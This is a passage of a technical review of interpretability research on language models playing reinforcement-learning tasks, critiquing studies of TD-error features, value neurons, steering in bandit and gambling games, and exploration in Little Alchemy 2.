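Demircan and colleagues searched inside Llama using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features. They recorded the residual stream after each of Llama's 80 layers at the word "pick", just before each choice. They added two versions of the game in which the rewards or the routes changed halfway through, because these changes produce large TD errors. This gave 18,000 vectors per layer, each with 8,192 numbers.

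They trained a separate SAE for each layer, with 16,384 possible features, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + β · (Σ f)²

where x is the recorded vector, x̂ is the reconstruction, f holds the feature activations and β is 0.00001. The second term pushes most features to zero. Only a few dozen features at most were active in any layer.

The matching then took three steps:

1. Run the fitted Q-learning model through the same history that Llama received, and note its Q-values and TD errors at every choice.
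2. Compute the correlation between each of these quantities and each SAE feature.
3. Keep the feature with the highest correlation.

A feature in block 34 matched the TD error best, with a correlation of 0.58, so the error accounts for about a third of the feature's variance. In plots of individual runs, both the feature and the TD error jumped when a reward or route changed unexpectedly. Other features tracked Q-values and immediate rewards, and these correlations grew gradually over the layers.

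The TD error in this comparison is an average over the last four steps, or two episodes, rather than the error from the latest step alone. Demircan and colleagues chose four steps because that gave a good fit to both the behaviour and the representations, so they partly adjusted the target to the activations they wanted to match.

### Switching the feature off

Correlation can't show that Llama uses the feature, so Demircan and colleagues tested Llama without it. Before each choice, they replaced the activations in block 34 with the SAE's reconstruction and set the feature to 0. Llama then earned significantly fewer points, and its choices became less likely under the Q-learning model. The choices did not become less likely when they instead switched off the block 34 feature with the lowest correlation to the TD error.

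Both conditions use the same SAE, so reconstruction errors can't explain the difference between them. But a feature unrelated to the TD error may have little to do with the game, which makes it a weak control. A stronger control would be to switch off a feature that represents the last reward, or whether Llama is at the apple or the orange. If Llama lost as many points that way, the drop would not be specific evidence of a TD error.

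Demircan and colleagues also multiplied the feature by −10, and its correlations with both Q-values and TD errors in later layers fell substantially. Their 2024 preprint instead describes this step as clamping the feature to −10, which would turn an activation of 0.5 into −10 rather than −5. SAE features are never negative on their own, so either operation pushes Llama into an unnatural state, and that alone might explain the weaker correlations. Setting the feature to 0 is a gentler change, so its result is more convincing.

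If the signal is a TD error, increasing and decreasing it should also have opposite effects on Llama's later choices, but these experiments don't test this. Suppose Llama has just earned 9 points by going right at the apple. Increasing the signal for that step should make Llama more likely to go right the next time it reaches the apple, without changing what it does at the orange. Decreasing the signal should make Llama less likely to go right at the apple. General damage to Llama's play would not produce this pattern.

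### A grid and a graph

In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of 50 Q-learning agents, each of which learned to cross a 5-by-5 grid with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move. Llama predicted the moves better when the record contained the true rewards rather than random ones. Removing the rewards did not affect its accuracy while the agents were exploring but lowered it later.

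Swapping the rewards' plus and minus signs had a smaller effect than removing the rewards. This is odd if Llama learns values from the rewards, because the swap makes the goal the worst square on the grid. The rewards may help partly by marking where the goal is.

The features matched the TD error more closely here. Demircan and colleagues picked four, each from a different layer, that had correlations of at least 0.75 with it. Switching these off significantly reduced Llama's accuracy, while switching off control features in the same layers had very little effect.

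This task also tested whether Llama was using a simpler strategy, proposed by a reviewer, of copying the action taken in the episode with the highest reward. In the small grid, this look-up rule and Llama made very similar predictions. In a 7-by-7 grid with random starting points, the rule fell to about chance while Llama still predicted well, so Llama can't have been relying on look-up alone. It could still have used a method other than Q-learning. The prompt gives positions as coordinates, so a model that had stored the goal's location could work out which way to go from any square.

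The third task had no rewards. Llama read 401 words produced by a random walk over a graph of 15 nodes in three groups, and predicted each next word. TD learning can be useful here too, because it can learn how often the walk will soon visit each node. For node s, M(s) is a list of these expected visits, one entry per node, with later visits discounted. The error is

δ = 1(s) + γ · M(s′) − M(s)

where 1(s) is a list with a 1 for the current node and 0 elsewhere.

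SAE features correlated with these expected visits at up to 0.62, and with a table of how often each node follows another at up to 0.49. Their correlation with TD errors reached 0.60, but their correlation with surprise, which measures how improbable the last step was according to the table, reached 0.18. Switching off the best TD feature, in block 64, lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The highest possible accuracy was 25%, because every node has four equally likely successors. Signals like the TD error soon reappeared in later layers, so Llama probably carries the same information along other paths.

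### Is the feature really a TD error?

Reward, surprise and the TD error often rise together, but a simple design can separate them.

| Points expected | Points received | TD error | Surprise (size of the error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | +6 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | −6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A reward signal has the same value in the first two rows, and surprise has the same value in the middle two. Only the TD error depends on both the expectation and the sign of the difference.

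The two-step game makes these quantities hard to tell apart. With a learning rate of 0.1, an action that always gives 8 points produces TD errors of 8, 7.2 and 6.5 on its first three visits, and the error is still 2.8 after ten visits, so it looks much like a reward signal that slowly fades. The mid-game changes help because a feature that merely faded with time would not jump again when they occur. However, a feature for surprise would also jump, so the changes don't distinguish it from TD error.

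The sign of the error is hard to check from the published plots because they rescale both signals to run from 0 to 1. An SAE feature can't be negative, so it can represent a disappointing result only by dropping below some positive resting level. Otherwise, a second feature would have to represent such results. The graph task provides the best evidence against the surprise explanation, but it used different SAEs and no rewards, so it can't establish what the feature in block 34 represents.

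The comparison with the short-sighted model has a similar weakness. Both models compute reward minus expected reward when an episode ends. They differ in kind only after the first move, which always earns 0, so the short-sighted error is 0 but the full TD error may not be. Checking the feature only after the first move would be a much better test than a correlation over the whole game, although averaging the errors over four steps makes it less precise.

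Another possibility is that a feature that rises in Llama after a good result reflects a general sense of things going well. *How's it going* describes how researchers at New York University trained language models in mazes made of emoji chosen to have no emotional associations. The difference between activations on rewarded and punished moves gave a direction that also separated correct from incorrect answers to maths and general-knowledge questions. Steering along this direction affected sentiment, confidence and the tendency to backtrack, even in models that had never trained on the maze. The Llama feature could be part of such a direction. If so, it might stay high when a good result was fully expected, as in the first row of the table.

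Choosing one feature from up to a few thousand active ones adds to the problem, because the highest of many correlations tends to overstate the true relationship. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation for the block 34 feature, since changing that feature also affected Llama's play. The greater risk is that the chosen feature represents something related to the TD error rather than the TD error itself. One remedy is to choose the feature using half of the runs, then test on the other half whether the TD error predicts its activation better than reward, surprise and the round number do together.

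The SAEs were also trained only on this game, so researchers can't use them to check whether the feature responds to large numbers, praise or sudden changes of topic, as they could with an SAE trained on ordinary text. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that their SAEs are specific to each task. *Priors in Time* raises a more general objection, that standard SAEs assume concepts are independent across time. A learning signal depends on what came before, so an SAE might spread it over several features or merge it with something else.

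Even a clear match would not show that Llama learns by correcting stored values. Because its input contains the whole history, Llama could use an attention head to compute an arm's average reward directly. If a layer then held both that average and the latest reward, a linear readout could recover their difference even if Llama did not use it. Transformers can do TD learning, as Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, but they study agents pretrained for reinforcement learning, whereas Llama learned to predict text.

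Demircan and colleagues found similar correlations in Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, so the result isn't unique to Llama. But both models played the two-step game worse than Llama did. Evidently, a model can contain features that correlate with TD errors and still use its rewards poorly.

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with dopamine, whose release in the brain resembles a TD error. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* reports that new findings support TD learning but do not fully rule out a rival theory, in which dopamine neurons signal whether a meaningful event is causally related to a recent one.

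### Value and dopamine neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for similar signals in models solving maths problems. The prompt contains no points, and the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct. The value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will get it right if it continues. Xu and colleagues estimated this by letting the model finish its answer several times from the end of each paragraph. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed when started just before a paragraph and 8 of 10 succeed when started just after it, the paragraph's TD error is about 0.5.

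The researchers trained small neural networks as probes for value and for the temporal-difference (TD) error, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. Less than 1% of the residual stream's coordinates were enough to predict value about as well as the full stream, and a similarly small set was enough for the TD error. The researchers call these coordinates value neurons and dopamine neurons, by analogy with the brain.

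The predictions are only moderately accurate. Before the model starts to answer, the value neurons score a question it will get right above one it will get wrong 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone achieves 62%. For the TD error, the rank correlation averaged 0.28 across the layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, counting only paragraphs where the error exceeded 0.3.

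The interventions had much stronger effects. Xu and colleagues zeroed 1% of the coordinates in one layer of the same Qwen model and measured its accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems. The unmodified model scored 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random coordinates | Chosen by a next-token probe | Chosen by Wanda, a pruning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
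| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

These controls are stronger than the single control feature in Llama's two-step game. Removing the layer 2 value neurons also cut accuracy on simpler maths problems from 93.0% to 52.8%, but hardly affected two tests of factual recall. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

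Answer length is another possible explanation. If the damage makes 0.2% of tokens go wrong in a way that ruins the answer, it will spoil about 45% of 300-token answers but only 1% of 5-token answers. Maths would then suffer far more than factual recall even if the coordinates had nothing to do with value. Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary. They note that the selected coordinates may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, and that a probe trained on different answers might select others. They also credit Nell Watson with an independent, pre-registered replication but give no details of its results.

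The evidence about dopamine neurons is less direct. In one example, removing the top 20% of value neurons from earlier layers shifted the peaks and troughs of a dopamine neuron, while removing random coordinates barely changed them. Xu and colleagues also used the dopamine probe to choose among four possible next steps in a solution. Average accuracy over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. The signal contains useful information, but a separate program made these selections, so the result doesn't show that the model itself uses the signal.

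Signals related to value also appear when a model works on its own answers, without any points in the prompt. These signals reflect how promising one answer is as a whole, but a bandit player needs a separate value for each arm and a way to compare them.

### Why an error signal doesn't explain exploration

An agent uses a TD error to revise its estimates, then uses a separate rule to choose an action from them. Greedy, UCB1 and epsilon-greedy can all use the same averages learned from the same errors, so finding the error signal in a model would not show which of these rules the model follows.

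The errors don't measure uncertainty about an arm's average either, so they can't serve as an uncertainty bonus. If an arm gives a reward of 1 on 60% of pulls and 0 otherwise, and the agent already values it at 0.6, each win gives an error of 0.4 and each loss an error of −0.6. The average squared error is 0.24 after 10 pulls and still 0.24 after 10,000, although the agent's estimate of the average has become about 32 times more precise.

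TD errors can contribute to exploration if an agent's initial values are too high, as with the greedy player that expects 0 from untried arms when every reward is negative. Each pull produces a negative error and lowers that arm's value, so the agent moves on to the others.

The three tasks Demircan and colleagues used provide little evidence about how Llama itself explores. A random program did the exploring in the two-step game, Q-learning agents did it in the grid, and the graph task involved no choices. Llama earned fewer points without the block 34 feature, probably because it made worse use of results already in its history.

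A bandit task with hand-written histories could test whether the feature affects exploration. Researchers would vary each arm's average reward and number of pulls independently, then switch the feature off. If the feature serves only to learn values, Llama's choices should depend less on the average rewards, but any preference for rarely tried arms should remain. If that preference also disappears, the feature carries more than a TD error.

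## Signals that can be read but do not control the choice

Steering made Mixtral's choices more varied, and switching off one feature lowered Llama 3 70B's score. But in a small study of bandits and a larger one of gambling, researchers could read a signal from a model's activations but couldn't use it to change what the model did.

### A classifier for pasted histories

Cohen, Malhotra and Hayes looked inside Llama 3 8B for signs of greedy play in *Can LLMs Understand Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks?*, a student poster from Binghamton University. The poster is unreviewed and gives few details, so its results need confirmation.

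The game had five coloured buttons that paid 0 or 1. Each prompt contained a prewritten history of play that was either greedy or "anti-greedy" (presumably from a player that avoided the leading button). At every layer, the researchers recorded the activations at the token naming the selected colour, reduced each vector to five numbers and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The classifier was more than 90% accurate in some layers.

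They also used the average difference between the greedy and anti-greedy activations as a steering vector, but it failed to make Llama more or less greedy. The small effect they saw seems to go in the wrong direction, since Llama was slightly greedier when they subtracted twice the vector than when they added the same amount.

The classifier may have succeeded because the two kinds of history look different. Suppose each history has 30 pulls and blue is the leading arm. A greedy history might contain 22 pulls of blue and 2 of each other colour, while an anti-greedy one contains 2 pulls of blue and 7 of each other colour. You could tell them apart by checking whether one colour has more than 15 pulls. Llama's activations would reflect this difference even if Llama would pull blue after both histories.

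The labels therefore describe the player that produced the history, not a decision by Llama. A better label would be the probability that Llama gives to the leading arm, compared across histories with the same number of pulls on each arm. The position of the recording also matters, because a transformer computes the activations at a colour's name only once that name is in its input. Those activations could affect what the model writes next, but not the choice of that colour.

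The poster reduced each vector to five numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which may have removed the signal that controls the choice. Llama 3 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and PCA kept only the five directions along which the vectors vary most. If the variances along those five are 50, 30, 20, 10 and 5, and the variance along a direction for uncertainty is 1, PCA discards the uncertainty direction, even if uncertainty alone decides the choice. The high accuracy means that greedy and anti-greedy prompts differ along the five directions PCA kept, as one would expect from two very different sets of text.

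PCA probably doesn't explain the failed steering, because the poster describes the steering vector as a difference between the activations themselves. The failure could instead come from the steering strength, the layer or the choice of labels.

In another test, Cohen and colleagues used histories produced by UCB and tried to predict Llama's activations from each arm's average reward and uncertainty bonus. This also failed, but the test seems to have examined neurons individually. Suppose an arm's average reward explains only 1% of the variance in each of 100 neurons, and the rest of each neuron's activity is independent noise. The reward would then explain about half the variance in the average of all 100. A linear probe would therefore detect a signal that a search through single neurons would almost entirely miss.

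### Choosing how much to bet

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models gambling games with a negative expected return. The models decided how much to bet and when to stop. In the main game they didn't choose among arms, so the study concerns risk-taking rather than exploration.

There are three games, and each starts with $100:

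- a slot machine that wins 30% of the time and pays three times the bet
- an investment game with three risky options, which win 10%, 25% or 50% of the time, and a safe option that ends the game
- a "mystery wheel" with three winning zones of different sizes, which the prompt describes only in words

Every risky choice returns 90 cents per dollar on average, so a player that wants the most money should stop immediately. The basic slot-machine prompt doesn't include the odds, so a first bet provides some information, but a $50 bet adds risk without revealing any more than a $5 bet. In the investment game, the prompt includes all the odds, so a player doesn't need to bet to learn them.

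Lee and colleagues tested six small or older models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They measured how often the models went bankrupt, what share of their balance the models bet (betting aggression), whether the models raised their bets after losses (loss chasing) and how often the models bet at least half their balance.

When every slot-machine bet was $10, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3% of games. When they chose their own bets, the rate ranged from 5% for Gemma to 72% for Llama. A player that bets $10 at a time needs many losses to go bankrupt, so part of this difference could come from larger bets. A separate experiment with Llama suggests that larger bets are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

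| Who sets the bet | Bankruptcies | Average bet | Games with another bet after the first loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game, at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% |
| Llama, once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% |
| Llama, every round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% |

Llama went bankrupt most often when its average bet was smallest, because it kept playing. It lasted an average of 15.9 rounds when it could revise its bet, compared with 1.0 when the game set the bet at $70.

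Asking a model to set its own profit target also increased risk. In the investment game, the average bankruptcy rate across the six models rose from about 19% to 36%. Most of the increase came from the four closed models. For Gemma and Llama together, the increase was 2 percentage points, within the margin of error.

### Reading the bet from the activations

Lee and colleagues ran the internal experiments only on Gemma and Llama because the closed models' activations aren't available. To read betting aggression, they first removed the part of each bet that the balance and round number could predict. They then fitted a linear regression on the 200 most relevant features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at layer 22.

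On the slot machine, the features explained 17% of the remaining variance for Gemma and 11% for Llama. This signal is weak but unlikely to be due to chance, because the explained variance fell to zero or below when the researchers shuffled the labels. A related readout for loss chasing also worked on prompts with instructions that were not in its training data.

Much of what the SAE features capture may already be in the game log. For Gemma, a regression on basic facts from the log explained 14% of the variance, the SAE features explained 17%, and the two together explained 20%. After Lee and colleagues expanded the log to 65 variables, the SAE features added 4.4 percentage points when the test data came from new games, but only 0.2 points when the researchers grouped the data by game state. Raw activations added about 6 points either way, so they contain information beyond the log, but the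 SAE features seem to capture little of it.

### One direction moves the bet and another does not

To find out whether any of these signals affects the bet, Lee and colleagues compared three directions. The behaviour-built direction comes from the model's own bets:

1. Calculate each bet as a share of the balance and subtract what the balance and round number predict.
2. Select the quarter of rounds with the largest remainders and the quarter with the smallest.
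3. At each layer, subtract the average activation of the low group from that of the high group.

The readout direction combines the directions of the 200 SAE features, using the regression weights. A balance direction tracks how much money the model has left.

The researchers either added a direction u to the activations h or removed whatever the activations already contained of it:

adding: h → h + d·σ·u
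removing: h → h − (h·u)·u

Here d is the dose, which ranged from −3 to 3, and σ is 3% of the typical length of the activation vector at that layer. They made the change in six neighbouring layers and used the same game states and random seeds at every dose. The table shows Gemma's results on the slot machine, with bets as a percentage of the balance.

| Direction | Change in bet per unit of dose | Distance from the random average | Change in bet after removal |
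|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-built | +4.6 points | 4.4 standard deviations | −3.7 points |
| SAE readout | +0.8 points | 0.8 standard deviations | −0.3 points |
| Balance | +0.7 points | 0.7 standard deviations | +4.6 points |

Adding the behaviour-built direction raised Gemma's bets far more than adding 20 random directions of the same length did. Removing it cut the average bet from 6.6% of the balance to 2.8%. Removing Llama's own behaviour-built direction cut its average bet from 21.1% to 15.9%. Adding that direction at the highest dose raised Llama's bets beyond the range produced by five random directions. The SAE readout failed both the adding and removing tests on both models.

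In a further experiment on Gemma, Lee and colleagues fitted a regression for betting aggression to raw activations instead of SAE features, and the resulting direction did change the bets. They rose from 3.4% of the balance at a dose of −2 to 20.6% at a dose of 3. The researchers did not compare this version with random directions, but the increase is large. It is evidence against the idea that the model represents betting aggression in one place and decides its bet in another. The problem seems to be how the SAE features combine into a direction. On Gemma, the researchers also copied the layer 22 readout to earlier layers, where it may not fit. That can't fully explain the failure, because on Llama they refitted the readout at every layer and it still failed.

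### How a direction can predict without causing

A model with two internal numbers illustrates the problem. One number, d, is the drive to bet, and the other, r, records how many rounds the model has lost in a row. Suppose the two are equal in every game that the researcher observes, because each loss raises both by 1. Three different models could then produce exactly the same data:

| Rule for the bet in dollars | Bet when d = r = 2 | Bet after adding 1 to r |
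|---|---|---|
| 10 + 10·d | 30 | 30 |
| 10 + 10·r | 30 | 40 |
| 10 + 20·d − 10·r | 30 | 20 |

In all three models, a probe that reads r predicts the bet perfectly, but steering along r has no effect in one model, raises the bet in another and lowers it in the third. Ordinary play can't show which rule a model follows, because d and r always vary together.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* If an edit pushes the activations along a direction in which they never vary in the data, the data are compatible with an effect of any size or sign. Correlations, probe weights and differences between group averages therefore cannot determine the edit's effect in that case.

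A researcher with access to the weights can do better by computing the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change in each activation on the output. In the three models above, the gradient for r is 0, 10 and −10. Guo and colleagues tested this method on models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, using prompts with known answers such as "In Turkey, people commonly speak". When switching off a single SAE feature changed the answer's probability, gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and probes in 17% to 35%.

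Probes do worse than guessing, perhaps partly because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens. For such a feature, the probe can never get the direction right. Gradients are limited too, because they measure the effect of a tiny change, and a strong steering vector can move the model beyond the range where that effect is a good guide.

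The reversed case also occurs in real models. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied vectors at the outputs of attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They built each vector in the usual way, by taking the average activation on texts with a concept, such as short-sightedness, and subtracting the average on texts without it. Some vectors detected the concept very well, but the model consistently expressed it less when these vectors were added.

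Torop and colleagues could tell whether a vector was inverted before the model had written anything, by looking at later attention heads that also detected the concept. These heads responded as if the concept were more present when an ordinary vector was added, and as if it were absent when an inverted one was added. Using this signal to decide when to flip a vector's sign improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

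An inverted vector could explain the slight backwards effect on the Binghamton poster, although the effect may well be noise. The gambling study has clearer examples on Llama, where the directions built from the investment game and the mystery wheel moved behaviour in their own games the opposite way from what their construction implied.

### Copying the goal at layer 22

Lee and colleagues also tried activation patching on Gemma, using prompts with and without an instruction to set a profit target. With the instruction, Gemma's average bet rose from 5.1% to 21.6% of its balance, and the share of decisions in which it stopped playing fell from 64% to 6%.

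Copying layer 22's output from a prompt with the goal instruction into one without it did not significantly raise the model's bets. The model bet 6.8% of its balance when the activations were copied at the last token, 7.9% when they were copied at the shared ending of the two prompts, and 8.1% when they were copied at all positions. These bets are statistically indistinguishable from the 5.1% it bet without the instruction and far below the 21.6% it bet with it. If layer 22 held the model's response to the goal, copying its output should have raised the bets.

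This is good evidence that the patched activations are not enough to produce the effect, but Gemma could still be using layer 22. The instruction adds tokens that the other prompt lacks, so their activations can't be patched in, though later layers may need to read them. As Gemma writes its answer, each new token also passes through the layers below 22, where it can attend to the original prompt, which doesn't contain the goal.

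The size of the next bet is a better outcome to measure than bankruptcy, which depends on many decisions. In another test, the researchers added the instruction itself for a single decision and then let the game continue. Bankruptcies went from 10.0% to 12.0%, about the same as with a random intervention (12.5%). If even the real instruction barely changes the bankruptcy rate when added for one round, a one-round patch that fails to change it wouldn't mean much.

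### How the claims changed

An earlier version of the gambling paper made much stronger claims about the model's internals. Lee and colleagues compared 211 games in which Llama went bankrupt with 6,189 in which it stopped voluntarily, and found 3,365 SAE features that differed between the two groups. They then replaced feature activations with one group's average and reported that 441 features causally controlled the outcome. They concluded that AI systems had developed human-like addiction mechanisms "at the neural level".

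The comparison has the same weakness as the one on the Binghamton poster. The researchers recorded the activations at the final decision, when a player about to go bankrupt usually has little money left. A feature that only tracks the balance would therefore differ between the groups. A voluntary stop can also follow either cautious play or a lucky run, as the researchers acknowledge in the later version.

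The patching results are stronger evidence because they involved changing the model. But each condition had only 30 trials, so a stopping rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the analysis covered 1,366 features. The summary also gives 29.6% as the fall in bankruptcies from "safe" features, but that figure is the rise in the stopping rate. The reported fall in bankruptcies was 14.2%.

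The third version uses "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour and calls the evidence from SAE readouts correlational. Its causal claim is now based on the direction built from behaviour. The newer experiments don't directly refute the earlier result, because replacing a feature with a group average is a different intervention from adding a weighted combination of 200 features. But they have better controls, and they don't support the idea that a feature that predicts the bet must also control it.

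### What a convincing test needs

Comparing a candidate direction with random ones is a basic requirement, and the number of random directions matters. A candidate that is no different from the random directions has a 1 in 21 chance of having the largest effect when there are 20 of them, but a 1 in 6 chance with five and a 1 in 4 chance with three. The Gemma result in the table used 20 random directions, the Llama result used five, and the tests of transfer between games used three. A standard deviation estimated from three or five values is also unreliable, so a score of 4 is weaker evidence for Llama than for Gemma.

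Random directions, like the shuffled EAST vector, are an easy baseline to beat. A harder baseline would be a direction built in the same way as the tested one, but for a different quantity.

Removing a direction shows whether the model relies on it in ordinary play, and the result can differ from that of adding it. On Gemma, adding the balance direction had no clear effect, but removing it raised the average bet by 4.6% of the balance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model's record of its balance reduces how much it bets. But the results may differ because removal was the bigger change. If activations normally have a large component along the direction, setting that component to zero changes them far more than adding a small amount does.

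A similar question remains open for the behaviour-built direction. Removing half of it from Gemma lowered the average bet to 2.6%, slightly below the 2.8% after full removal. If the bet depended smoothly on the direction, removing half should usually have a smaller effect than removing all of it. This was the case for Llama, where the average bet was 18.5% after half removal and 15.9% after full removal.

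The hardest requirement is that a direction transfers to new settings. Before adding Gemma's directions across its three games, Lee and colleagues made ten main predictions and required eight to come true. Seven did, and all three failures were on the mystery wheel, where Gemma already chose to spin 82% of the time and had little room to increase. The effect also changed with the wording of the prompt. The direction built from behaviour raised bets by 3.6% of the balance per unit of dose with the plain prompt, 4.7% when the prompt asked for a profit target and 2.2% when it told the model to maximise its reward.

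Quirke (2026) shows why transfer needs its own controls in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, a study of attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one example, Qwen 2.5 had to add or subtract clock times. Five heads seemed to be responsible:

- Switching them off damaged time arithmetic much more than other tasks.
- A simple classifier could read information about the task from their activations.
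- Restoring the leading head's activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

If these heads carried the instruction to add, moving their activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Doing this raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21, but the corresponding rise was 1.34 when the activations came from another subtraction prompt, so the heads were moving general information about the prompt rather than the operation.

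None of the heads that Quirke tested passed all four tests. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, so other heads may still carry an operation from one prompt to another. The method recovered known transferable signals in simpler settings, which makes it less likely that it missed every such signal here. But in a small network trained for the purpose, it found one with only one of three random starting points.

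A bandit version of this test could separate exploration from the name of an arm. The researcher would copy activations from one history into another, with three arms in each:

| Arm | History that supplies the activations | History that receives them |
|---|---|---|
| A | average 0.60, 15 pulls | average 0.60, 15 pulls |
| B | average 0.40, 5 pulls | average 0.40, 15 pulls |
| C | average 0.40, 15 pulls | average 0.40, 5 pulls |

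Suppose the model picks B after the history on the left because it has rarely tried that arm. If the copied activations carry a general preference for uncertain arms, patching them into the other history should make the model more likely to pick C. If they carry the answer "B", the patch should make it more likely to pick B. If the patch only adds noise, the probabilities of B and C should rise about equally.

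A rise in the probability of B could also mean that the activations encode how few pulls B has, which the model then uses to explore. To check this, the researcher can patch in activations from a history where all arms have equal pulls and the model picks B because it has the highest average. If these raise the probability of B just as much, the original patch probably carries the choice of B rather than the uncertainty about it.

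## Exploration in tasks without a fixed set of arms

In a bandit task, the prompt lists the arms, and a player explores by trying those it knows little about. In many other tasks, the player has to think of the options itself. Two studies have looked inside language models for signs of exploration on such tasks. The models combine elements to discover new ones in one study and name animals in the other. Both studies found internal signals related to what they call exploration, but neither signal is clearly the same as an uncertainty bonus in a bandit.

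### A game of combining elements

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* uses the video game Little Alchemy 2. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time. Water and fire make steam, for example, which the player can use in further combinations. The game has 720 elements and 259,560 possible pairs, of which only 3,452 (1.3%) produce anything. The rules are fixed, so the player learns nothing by trying the same pair twice.

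The researchers distinguish two drives to explore. Uncertainty is high for elements the player has rarely used:

U = √(ln T / (n + 1))

where T is the number of attempts so far and n is the number that used the element. After 100 attempts, U is 1.07 for an element used 3 times and 0.43 for one used 24 times. This is almost the same formula as the bonus in UCB1.

Empowerment is high for elements that may open up many further combinations. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. The empowerment of a pair is

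E(pair) = P(pair works) · Σ P(result is i) · E(i)

For example, a pair with a 20% chance of making an element worth 80 has an empowerment of 16, while a pair with a 90% chance of making an element worth 1 has only 0.9. The researchers took the starting values from a neural network built for an earlier study of human players. They raised an element's value after a successful combination and lowered it slightly after a failure.

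Empowerment differs somewhat from exploration in bandit tasks. The aim of the game is to discover as many elements as possible, so an element that leads to 83 others has a high expected payoff, much like an action with a high Q-value. A player who picks "human" because of what the word means may be exploiting prior knowledge. If a model makes little use of empowerment, the cause could be poor long-term planning rather than a weak tendency to explore.

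### Scores of people and models

Each model made 500 attempts per game.

| Player | Elements discovered, on average |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

Two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did significantly better than people, although according to the paper's abstract only o1 did. All five models tested date from 2024 or January 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

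The human average probably comes mostly from shorter games, because the 29,493 people in the data made about 159 attempts each on average and 90% stopped before 500. The comparison therefore exaggerates o1's lead and makes GPT-4o look closer to people than it was. A prompt that urged GPT-4o to try more varied pairs and avoid repeats did not significantly improve its score.

The number of discoveries also doesn't show why a player did badly. A model that finds 25 elements may have tried too few new pairs, or it may have guessed badly which pairs would work. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, offer a way to separate exploration from exploitation in mazes and grids of rooms with hidden rewards. They calculate the best score a player could get using only what it has seen so far, then split the regret in two:

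exploration gap = best possible score − best score given what the player has seen
exploitation gap = best score given what the player has seen − actual score

Suppose a maze offers 20 points, and the player could earn 14 from the rewards it has found but collects only 9. The exploration gap is 6 and the exploitation gap is 5. Grams and colleagues report that most language models struggled to explore these environments, and that they explored less of them when the task required longer plans.

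### Which drive guided the choices

A regression compared the two drives in the element game by using an available element's uncertainty, its empowerment and the attempt number to predict whether a player would use it. Most models had an empowerment weight near zero, significantly lower than people's. The exception was o1, which had a higher empowerment weight than people and the highest uncertainty weight of any player. It therefore didn't succeed by relying less on uncertainty.

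A higher uncertainty weight may reflect more random choices rather than directed exploration. The weight rose with sampling temperature, while the empowerment weight did not change significantly. A model that keeps repeating old pairs favours familiar elements, which pushes its uncertainty weight down. A higher temperature makes choices more random, which would bring the weight back up towards zero without favouring rarely used elements. Consistent with this, the models repeated fewer pairs at higher temperatures, but most of their new pairs produced nothing.

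A model can also mention a promising element in its reasoning and then not use it. After 200 attempts, DeepSeek-R1 had found 48 elements, and its written reasoning included combinations with "continent", which the researchers regard as a high-empowerment element. It then chose city and water as a possible way to make a port or harbour.

### Do models decide too early?

The researchers asked whether models that ignore empowerment represent it at all. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each layer of Llama 3.1 70B on the activations for the elements available at each attempt. In each layer, they looked for the feature that correlated most strongly with uncertainty, the one that did so with empowerment, and the one that best predicted whether Llama would choose the element. They repeated the analysis on the 8B model. The table shows the layer where each signal was strongest.

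| Quantity | Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 2 | 7 |
| Choice | 1 | 15 |
| Empowerment | 72 | 22 |

In the 70B model, the highest correlation was 0.73 for uncertainty and 0.55 for empowerment. Because the signals for uncertainty and choice peak so early, the researchers suggest that the model decides before it processes empowerment, which they call "thinking too fast."

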